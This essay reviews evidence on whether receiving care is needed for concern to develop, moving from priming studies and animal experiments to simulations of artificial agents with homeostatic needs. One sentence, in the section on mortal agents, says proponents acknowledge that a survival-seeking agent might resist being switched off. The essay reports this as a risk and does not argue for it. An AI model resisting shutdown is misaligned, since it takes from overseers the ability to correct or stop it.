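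Independent teams that closely repeated well-known priming experiments in other areas of social psychology have mostly failed to get the original results. Security priming may be more reliable, particularly when people spend several minutes thinking about someone they love instead of glimpsing a word. To find out, teams with no stake in the theory would need to publish their plans beforehand and repeat the tarantula experiment with many more people.

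### Why priming cannot test the effects of childhood

Even a perfectly reliable priming effect would show little about how concern develops. *The Dual Function Model of Attachment Security Priming* distinguishes a fairly stable part of attachment security from a part that varies with the situation. Priming changes the second part, so it shows how an adult responds to feeling temporarily safer, whatever her childhood was like.

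The feeling of security that priming produces also fades. In *The Effectiveness of Attachment Security Priming in Improving Positive Affect* (2020), Rowe, Gold and Carnelley reviewed 30 studies of priming and mood. A single reminder had fairly short-lived effects. Repeating it over several days kept people feeling secure for longer, but in two studies that checked a day after the last reminder, the benefit had begun to shrink. Years of comfort in childhood might work in the same way but more strongly, or they might do something different, such as teaching a child how to comfort others.

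Gillath, Shaver and Mikulincer suggest that adults can get their sense of security from good care in childhood, from later relationships or from their present surroundings. A student who pictures her best friend may become more compassionate without drawing on anything her parents did. Because the method relies on people having someone to think of, it can't show how a person who had never been comforted would respond. The experiments support the idea that feeling safe makes it easier to act on concern a person already has.

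### Monkeys raised without mothers

Researchers can control how an animal is raised throughout its early life. In the 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave eight infant rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers each, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For four of the infants, only the wire mother provided milk, but they still spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. This was evidence against the view that babies love their mothers simply for feeding them.

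Harlow and his colleagues later raised monkeys in closed chambers, with food and warmth but no contact with other monkeys. Those that spent their first three months alone mostly recovered once they had company. After six months of isolation, monkeys were fearful and hardly played with others, and after a year they had almost no normal social behaviour.

The researchers also studied how these deprived females treated their own babies. The females had grown up alone in wire cages, where they could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. Many ignored their babies or pushed them away when they tried to nurse. Others bit their babies or crushed them against the floor, and some of the babies died.

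The neglectful mothers in Harlow's experiments had felt hunger and fear like any other monkey, so having needs of their own was clearly not enough to make them good mothers. But the experiments don't show that they neglected their babies because they had lacked a mother's care, since they had also missed out on play, touch and any chance to watch others raise young. Females who grew up without mothers but with other young monkeys usually looked after their babies adequately, even though peers can't provide much care. Many of the neglectful mothers also treated a second baby better than the first.

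Even the effects of isolation were partly reversible. In 1971 Harlow and Stephen Suomi placed four males that had been isolated for their first six months with normal three-month-old females. The females clung to the males and later drew them into play, and after 26 weeks the males behaved almost normally. Many of the Romanian adoptees likewise went on to form ordinary relationships after a terrible start. However, none of these experiments tested whether a previously isolated monkey would respond to another monkey's distress.

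### Rats and voles that received different care

Isolation experiments are too extreme to show whether ordinary differences in care matter. Some mother rats lick and groom their pups much more than others do, and daughters tend to mother as their own mothers did. In 1999 Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and their colleagues tested whether daughters inherit this habit or acquire it from the care they receive.

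The researchers watched mothers during the first days after birth and picked those that licked their pups unusually often or unusually rarely. They then swapped some pups between the two kinds of mother within hours of birth. They moved no more than two of the 12 pups in any litter, because an unfamiliar litter might have changed how the mother behaved. Other pups went to a new mother of the same kind as their own, which showed whether being moved had an effect by itself.

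Females raised by foster mothers later licked their own pups about as much as their foster mothers had licked them. When high-licking foster mothers raised the daughters of low-licking mothers, the daughters became high-licking mothers themselves and were less fearful in an unfamiliar open space.

In a second experiment, the researchers briefly handled the pups of low-licking mothers every day, which made the mothers lick more. The daughters in these litters became high-licking mothers too, and so did the granddaughters, although nobody had handled the granddaughters as pups.

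This experiment is much stronger evidence that care has a causal effect than anything available for children. The researchers chose which mother raised each pup, so genes can't explain the result. The experiment supports a version of the weak care claim, that better care makes rats give more care to their own young. It doesn't test the strong claim, because low-licking mothers still feed their pups and keep them warm, and their daughters still raise healthy young.

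Pup licking in rats is very different from human concern for others. A rat's mothering depends heavily on the hormones of pregnancy and birth, and females that have never had young usually avoid pups at first. Humans, by contrast, often care for adults and for children who are not their own.

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, are a closer match in this respect. Both parents look after the young, and voles without offspring often huddle over and groom a pup they have never met.

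Karen Bales and her colleagues (2007) moved vole families to clean cages soon after the pups were born, carrying some families in a cup without touching them and picking others up by hand. Other research had shown that parents lick and groom their pups more after a brief disturbance of this kind. As adults, males whose families had not been handled gave less care to unfamiliar pups than males whose families had been handled. Females showed no such difference, but handling affected how readily they bonded with a mate.

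Todd Ahern and Larry Young (2009) compared voles raised by both parents with voles raised by their mother alone. Pups with only a mother spent more time uncovered in the nest, received less licking and grooming, and matured more slowly. Only the females later gave less care to an unfamiliar pup, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Both sexes were slower to bond with a mate.

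Both studies found that early care can affect how voles treat young that are not their own, but they differ on which sex it affects. Pups raised by a single parent are licked less, but their nest is also colder and they have one less adult to learn from, so the lack of licking may not be the cause. If caring for other voles' pups uses the same brain mechanisms as parenting, as evolutionary theorists suspect, that care may not extend to adults in distress.

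### Which strangers a rat will free

To study whether rats help other adults, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate trapped in a narrow plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door, but had to discover this for itself. Over 12 daily one-hour sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to free their companion. Only 5 of 40 learned to open the door when the tube was empty or held a toy rat, or when the companion was nearby but not trapped.

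In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used the same test to find out which rats would get help. They used two strains, one white and one with a black hood. White rats freed white strangers as readily as cage-mates, but did not free black-hooded strangers. After living with one black-hooded rat for two weeks, a white rat freed black-hooded strangers too.

The researchers then gave newborn white pups to black-hooded mothers and kept them away from other white rats. As adults, these rats freed strangers from the black-hooded strain that had raised them, but not strangers from their own white strain.

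The result is strong evidence that early company influences which strangers a rat helps, but weaker evidence about the effects of care. The foster mothers differed from the birth mothers in strain rather than in how well they looked after their pups, and the pups also grew up with black-hooded littermates. Two weeks with a companion had a similar effect in adults, so a rat doesn't need to be raised by rats of a particular strain to help others of that strain.

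Rats may become more selective about whom they help as they grow up. In 2022 Jocelyn Breton and colleagues found that adolescent rats freed trapped strangers of another strain as well as strangers of their own. Rats may therefore start out helping strangers of any strain and come to prefer familiar strains only later, as social experience limits whom they help.

Priming experiments suggest that feeling safe can reduce a similar preference in humans without any new contact. In five studies reported in Mikulincer and Shaver's *Attachment Theory and Intergroup Bias* (2001), reminders of security made people react less negatively to outsiders. *Priming attachment security and outgroup humanization* reports more empathy for an out-group after such reminders, even in people with insecure attachment styles.

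In another experiment, Mikulincer and Shaver asked 120 Jewish Israeli students to prepare a portion of hot sauce for someone who disliked spicy food. Students gave more sauce to a person with an Arab name than to one with a Jewish name, unless the researchers had first flashed the name of someone who made the students feel secure. Those students gave both people the same small amount. However, less hostility does not necessarily mean more concern, and these studies share the weaknesses of other priming research.

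The rats' motives are also disputed. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues argued in 2014 that a rat frees a trapped companion because it wants company. In another experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal's team found that rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing trapped companions but still opened the tube for chocolate. This suggests that a rat helps only if the other's plight upsets it, so it may be acting out of personal distress rather than concern. Reminders of security seem to work differently, since they made students both calmer and more willing to help.

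Few experiments have tested whether the quality of early care affects this kind of helping. In 2021 Aikaterini Kalamari and colleagues separated three-day-old rat pups from their mothers for 24 hours. As adults, the rats had to press a lever an increasing number of times to free a trapped cage-mate. The separated rats worked as hard as the others. All the rats worked harder to reach a companion that was not trapped than to free a trapped one, which supports Silberberg's explanation. A day's separation is mild compared with what Harlow's monkeys went through, and a pup that returns to a good mother may soon make up for the care it missed.

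## Artificial agents built with needs of their own

Every person, monkey and rat in these experiments could go hungry or get hurt. Researchers could change who looked after them but could not raise one without needs. An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its designers decide whether it has needs and, separately, whether anyone helps to meet them.

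Several researchers have proposed making artificial agents vulnerable so that they come to care about others. In the simulations that test this idea most directly, an agent with needs fed a hungry partner only when the programmers also made the partner's hunger count as the agent's own.

### Machines with something to lose

The proposal owes much to the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A living thing has a goal of its own, to stay alive. It does this through homeostasis, keeping its temperature, energy and other bodily states within the range it can survive. In animals with minds, feelings reflect how well this is going. Man and Damasio think a machine that regulated itself similarly might have something equivalent to feelings, and might care about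 what it does.

An agent with needs of its own has to be breakable. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot with soft, sensor-filled skin that could detect a cut and start a repair.

Man and Damasio suggested two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They thought a robot would behave ethically if there were an "obligatory link" between its feelings and those of others, and did not expect self-preservation alone to make robots kind. A robot could have needs without that link, so their proposal requires more than giving it needs.

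In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente, Man, Damasio and colleagues argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and perform sympathy. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic.

In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes a design in which internal variables represent an AI's health. Bad actions would upset these variables and good ones would steady them. Crable also points out that human sociopaths, unlike AI, fear consequences for themselves. But this suggests that sociopaths are already vulnerable and lack something else.

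### Deriving care from mortality

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, try to show how care could follow from having a body. They begin with two conditions drawn from Martin Heidegger's philosophy. The first is that the agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or its decision-making process. The second is that unless the agent keeps spending energy, it drifts towards states it cannot return from, such as death.

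An agent in this position has a reason to keep its options open as well as to stay alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the term "empowerment" for, roughly, how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Because a dead agent has no influence, an agent that tries to stay empowered for a long time will avoid dying, and it will be wary of doing anything it can't undo.

It is easier to give an agent needs of its own than to get it to care about others. One argument is that other agents affect what it will be able to do, so their welfare matters to its own future. It may also gain options by coordinating with them, and come to treat them as part of an expanded self. But a farmer has the same kind of reason to keep an ox healthy, and that reason disappears when the ox is too old to work. An agent could also keep its options open by controlling others.

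Another argument is that a mortal agent can extend its striving past its death by helping others who will outlive it. This assumes that the agent wants something to continue after it dies, and that it would choose to help other agents survive rather than, for example, build a monument to itself.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent sought as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. The agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move more, though it had no explicit goal of helping. But it did this when the pet's states were part of what it represented, so the pet's freedom presumably added to the variety the agent was seeking.

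Some proponents of building artificial agents with needs of their own acknowledge that an agent that wants to survive might resist being switched off, but they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

### What the proposals say about being cared for

Being raised or comforted has no role in the 2025 argument, and neither the abstracts of the 2019 and 2023 papers nor the Science News article mentions it. Where human care for machines comes up, it is a reason they lack feelings. Science News explains that a robot doesn't need feelings if people keep its wiring, power and temperature in order. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly note that constant human maintenance has insulated artificial agents from the pressures of life.

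A newborn baby depends on other people to keep her alive, much as a robot on a permanent power supply depends on them for energy, but she has plenty of feelings. One difference is that her parents don't prevent every need from arising. She gets hungry before someone feeds her, which is how Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think she learns what hunger is, whereas the robot never runs low on energy. A robot that has to maintain its own energy supply does run low, but it may have nobody who responds.

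### How the simulated agents work

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested how needs contribute to helping in three simple simulated worlds. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, describe the same experiments more fully and add a new one. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that bring more reward over time.

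These are homeostatic agents. Each has an energy level and a set point where that level should be. Its "drive", D, measures how far it is from the set point, and the reward for each step depends on how much the drive falls:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. A hungry agent that eats gets a positive reward, an agent that stays comfortable gets zero, and one that becomes hungrier gets a negative reward.

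The simplest task imitates Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food.

At each step, the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food, which makes the Partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

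Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. In two of them, it could observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In two, they used homeostatic coupling, which they call affective empathy, by adding the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

D = D of the Possessor + w × D of the Partner

They set the weight, w, at 0.5, so the Partner's hunger counted half as much as the Possessor's.

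| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner | What the Possessor learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| Affective | No | Yes | Shared often, giving the Partner more than it needed |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Shared mainly when the Partner was low |

Knowing about the Partner's need was useful only to agents that already had a motive to meet it. This matches the distinction between cognitive empathy and concern in people.

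### A worked example

In this task the drive is −ln P, where P is the desirability of a state. Yoshida and Man set P at 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of ln 19, or about 2.94.

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high, the Partner's is low, and β is 1. If an uncoupled Possessor eats, its energy stays high and its reward is 0. If it passes the food instead, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, so its expected reward is −0.1 × 2.94 = −0.29. It therefore does better by eating, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry.

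For a coupled Possessor, raising the Partner's energy reduces the combined drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. Subtracting 0.29 for the Possessor's own risk leaves an expected reward of 1.18 for passing, while eating still brings 0. The table shows the same calculation for every combination of energy levels.

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Uncoupled: eat | Uncoupled: pass | Coupled: eat | Coupled: pass |
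|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.18 |
| High | High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |

Sharing leaves the coupled agent better off only when the Partner is hungry and the agent itself is not. With a weight below 0.1 it would never share, and with a weight above 1 it would feed the Partner first even when both were hungry. These figures cover only the next step, while the simulated agents learned to maximise reward over many steps.

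The uncoupled agents' failure to share was largely predictable. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always best for a Possessor rewarded only for its own energy, so an agent that learns well will keep eating. The experiment confirms this and shows that coupling is enough to change the behavior.

### When both agents need help

In a second task, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other end. Energy now varied continuously, and the drive was the square of the distance from the set point, so a unit of food relieved a very hungry agent more than a slightly hungry one. Again, only coupled agents learned to help.

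In the third task, both agents move around a field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move, and either may get stuck by accident until the other brings food. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, but uncoupled agents didn't, even though each could need rescuing later.

This result counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care. But the agents also had little incentive to help others in return for later help. Each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the learning method discounted future rewards so steeply that one 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. Agents that discounted the future less might have learned to trade favours, though that would be reciprocity rather than concern.

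### Learning to read a partner's expression

In these tasks, each agent had direct access to the other's energy level. Animals have to work out each other's needs from faces, cries and movements, so in 2025 Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that changed with its energy. Both agents produced expressions in the same way.

The Possessor could observe its own expression and energy, so it could learn how the two were related. It then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression, much as a person who knows how her own face feels when she is in pain might recognise pain in someone else. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of squares, with 95% confidence intervals, when the agents had or had not learned to read expressions.

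| Condition | After learning to read expressions | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

Reading expressions didn't help the uncoupled agents. Coupled agents survived much longer even when they read expressions with an untrained, random network, which surprised Yoshida and Man. Learning clearly improved survival only in the full condition.

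This is the best evidence in these experiments that having needs helps an agent, because one that gets hungry can use its own hunger to recognise another's. But the benefit is cognitive empathy, and the method works because the two agents express hunger in the same way. A robot whose "hunger" is a flat battery could not use it in this way to recognise hunger in a human face.

### What the designers supplied

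Coupling splits the Possessor's reward into two parts:

reward = β × (fall in its own drive) + β × w × (fall in the Partner's drive)

The second part rewards the agent for making the Partner better off. A programmer could reward an agent with no needs in the same way, and it would share food too. The Possessor's own needs mean that it gives something up by sharing, but they don't motivate it to share.

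In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) tried to answer this objection with a simpler agent that plans ahead using fixed rules. The partner's distress alters the agent's own internal state, and the agent chooses the actions it predicts will leave that state in the best condition. It gets no separate reward for the partner's welfare.

In a one-step task, the agent switched from eating to sharing once the coupling weight reached about 0.91. Compared with eating, sharing lowered the agent's final energy level from 0.79 to 0.54 and raised its partner's from 0.19 to 0.44. Helping stopped when Sanyal turned the coupling off or fed the agent a false signal of the partner's energy.

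Sanyal's design is closer to how a body works than a simple bonus is. But it was still Sanyal who chose to let the partner's distress affect the agent and set the strength of that effect. Sanyal also acknowledges that without this coupling, information about the partner could not influence the agent's choices. The result therefore can't show that observation never leads to helping in more complex systems.

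Coupling didn't guarantee a rescue either. When Sanyal made food less nourishing and raised the energy needed to stay alive, none of the coupling weights tested, up to 1, was enough for the agent to save its partner in time.

Coupling also resembles personal distress more than empathic concern, because the agent acts to reduce a disturbance in itself. A distressed toddler can turn away or leave the room, but these agents could not shut out their partner's distress, so helping was their only relief. If looking away were possible and easier than sharing food, a coupled agent would probably learn to do that instead.

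### The omission argument

A critic could object that designs based on vulnerability copy only half of what makes people caring. The argument goes like this:

1. Every person who feels concern for others was once an infant who depended on someone's care.
2. That care did more than keep the infant alive. Without it, concern would not have developed.
3. Whatever concern needs in order to develop in people, it also needs in artificial agents.
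4. Vulnerability-based designs give agents needs, but nobody who cares for them.
5. These designs therefore lack something that concern requires.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is true of everyone but gives the second little support. Everyone who feels concern for others was also once fed milk, but that doesn't mean milk produces concern.

The argument's second premise is the strong care claim, which the studies of institutions neither establish nor refute. If we replace it with the weak care claim, the argument supports only the conclusion that these designs may leave out something that would make agents more caring or change whom they care about.

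The third premise is the most doubtful. What a child needs to acquire an ability depends on how children develop, and a machine may acquire the same ability in another way. For example, a child has to learn arithmetic, usually from other people, but a calculator can add as soon as it is built. A critic could reply that concern is real only if it grew out of a relationship, but that would settle the matter by definition and provide no information about how the machine behaves.

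The premise is more plausible for proposals that rely on the human case. If someone argues that vulnerability will make machines caring because it makes people caring, it is fair to ask what else was present when people became caring. Christov-Moore and colleagues rely partly on this kind of reasoning when they point to how living things came to look after one another.

The fourth premise is true of the food-sharing task, where the Partner can't do anything for the Possessor. It is less clearly true of the field task, where one agent may have rescued another many times during training. But agents in the field task learned to rescue each other only if they were already coupled, so we can't tell from this experiment whether being rescued makes an agent more helpful.

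### Installing what children acquire

The simplest reply to the omission argument is that engineers can build into an agent whatever a child gains from care. Yoshida and Man did something like this when they set the coupling weight at 0.5. If coupling is what an agent without a childhood lacks, engineers can supply it directly.

The strength of this reply depends on what care does for children. If it mainly makes other people's distress matter to them, a coupling weight may be a fair substitute. But attachment theorists think comfort also teaches a child to stay calm enough to help. Raising the coupling weight would not teach an agent this, and might make matters worse. In Sanyal's simulations, helping left the helper much worse off at the highest weight.

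The simulated agents also had only one possible partner. Programmers building agents to live among many people would have to decide whose distress counts, and how much. Rats seem to learn part of this from the rats they live with, and children may learn it partly from how adults respond to their distress. Programmers could write the rules themselves, but they would need to anticipate many more situations than the simulation's choice between eating and sharing.

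### Innate drives

Another reply is that children may not acquire much of their concern for others from being cared for. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that human kindness depends on innate social drives, which he traces to evolutionarily old parts of the brain such as the hypothalamus. In his view, raising an AI in a loving family would not make it kind if it lacked those drives. Engineers would first have to find out how the drives work and build something similar.

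The twin studies give this view some support, but they can't show what innate drives would do in a child who received no care. Byrnes's view also conflicts with the needs claim, because hunger and fear of injury are not social drives, and an animal can have both without caring whether others suffer.

Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* gives needs a larger role. An agent that learns from its own injuries that pain is bad may come to treat another agent's pain as bad too, if it represents the two in similar ways. Keeping the representations completely separate would be inefficient, because the agent would have to learn and store every concept twice. On this account, the agent would have more empathy for those who resemble it.

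If this theory is right, an agent with needs could develop concern without a caregiver or a coupling weight. Yoshida and Man's results don't count against it, because their program calculated the reward from the agent's actual energy level. The agent never had to learn what was good or bad for it, so it could not mistakenly apply that lesson to someone else.

But the agent would also have reasons to correct the mistake. Feeding someone else doesn't relieve its own hunger, so it would keep learning from experience to tell its hunger from the other's. The theory needs to explain why some of the overlap would survive.

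### Coordination as a substitute for a relationship

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that care could also develop between agents that gain from working together. Two robots that repeatedly repair each other would have a history of giving and receiving help, even though neither raised the other. Each might learn to recognise the other's needs and to count on its help.

Robots that help each other because both benefit have a relationship more like a friendship or a business partnership than like the one between a baby and her parents. A baby can offer almost nothing in return for being fed at night. If she learns anything about care from this, it may be that people help those who can't repay them. The robots would learn a different lesson, and might have no reason to help an agent that is useless to them, such as the trapped Partner in the food-sharing task.

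### Robots with caregivers

Some roboticists have given care a direct role in how a robot develops. Researchers in developmental robotics try to build robots that acquire abilities in stages, as children do. *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) applies this approach to empathy. A robot would first learn to synchronise its movements with objects, then with a caregiver who adapts to it, and later with other people. Along the way, it would learn to distinguish itself from others and to control its own emotional state.

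Asada describes a robot experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, based on the way parents often copy or exaggerate a baby's expression. The robot's face changed with its internal state, and a human caregiver responded with a similar, exaggerated expression. The robot learned to associate the caregiver's expression with its own state at the time. Later, when it saw a person make that expression, it could enter the matching state and show it on its own face.

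Yoshida and Man's agents learned a similar skill by observing only themselves. The advantage of learning from a caregiver is that the robot's face doesn't have to work like the caregiver's, because the caregiver shows the robot which expressions correspond.

However, the caregiver in this experiment copied the robot's feelings without relieving them. Such copying may teach a robot to share another person's expression and the state behind it, which is closer to emotional contagion than to concern. Asada thinks sympathy also requires the robot to keep its own state separate from the other person's. He said in 2014 that no model yet explained the whole course of development.

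Asada also suggests that relying on caregivers may help human infants learn by giving them more time for play and imitation that serves no immediate purpose. Young monkeys, by contrast, have to learn useful actions early to survive. Asada offers this as an interpretation of disputed findings about the brain. If it is right, making a young machine fend for itself could leave it less time for social learning.

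Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, gives vulnerability a larger role. A robot would first have a system for feeling pain, then learn to share the pain it observes in others. It would recall what happened when it was in a similar situation and use that memory to relieve the other's pain. If someone had once relieved its own pain, it might also learn from that memory how to comfort others, although a robot that had always repaired itself could have useful memories too.

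### Machines that give care

Other proposals concern AI systems giving care rather than having received it. In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He pointed out that a baby can get its mother to do what it needs even though she is more capable. People might be safer with a very intelligent AI if it felt towards them as a mother feels towards her child.

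Hinton's proposal resembles Bowlby's idea of a caregiving system, with humans as the ones in need. It doesn't require the AI to have been a baby. But Harlow's monkeys that were raised without mothers often neglected their own young, which suggests that a caregiving instinct may need the right experience to work. Whether a machine's instinct would need similar experience depends on how engineers built it.

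The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that people come to love children largely through looking after them. Her account gives experience a larger role than Hinton's proposal does, but the experience is the carer's. A robot might likewise become more attached to people by caring for them, whether or not anyone had ever cared for it. A study comparing robots with and without such practice would therefore not test the claim about being cared for.

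### An experiment on being cared for

None of the simulations described here compared agents that received care with otherwise identical agents that did not. Researchers could make this comparison by giving all the agents the same needs and learning program and varying only how they were "raised".

| Group | Upbringing | What the comparison could show |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | A carer feeds the agent when it signals hunger | The effect of responsive care |
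| Fed on schedule | The agent gets the same food at the same times as an answered agent, whatever it signals | Whether a response matters, or only the food |
| Self-feeding | The agent can feed itself from the start | Whether depending on others matters |
| Onlooker | The agent is on the same schedule, but watches a carer respond to another agent | Whether seeing care is enough |

All the agents would then learn to feed themselves, so that no group had an advantage in finding food. In the test, each would meet a hungry stranger that had never fed it and could not help it in return. Sharing would use some of the agent's energy and bring it no reward. The agent could also look away to shut out the stranger's signals. Looking away would suggest something like personal distress, while continuing to help despite having this easy escape would be closer to concern.

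The hardest part of designing such an experiment is deciding what care can change in the agent. If the agent's reward depends only on its own energy, as in Yoshida and Man's uncoupled conditions, keeping the food will remain its best choice however kindly a carer has treated it. But if programmers write a rule that strengthens coupling whenever a carer responds, they will have built in the result they are testing for.

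A fairer test would use a general learning method the researchers had chosen beforehand for other reasons. For example, the agent could learn for itself which situations are good or bad, as in Conjecture's theory. An answered agent might come to value the sight of another agent because that sight often came before food. Valuing that sight would not alone give it a reason to feed a hungry stranger, so the test should not involve its carer.

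The researchers should also run every group with coupling installed. If responsive care made no difference to coupled agents, that would support the reply that engineers can install what children acquire. Care might instead make them better at coping with a partner's distress, or willing to help a wider range of strangers.

Random differences between runs could easily look like an effect of upbringing, so each group would need many agents. Researchers would need about 64 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. That would be a large trial with children, but it is a small number of computer runs. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with several learning methods, since a result from only one might reflect the method more than the care.
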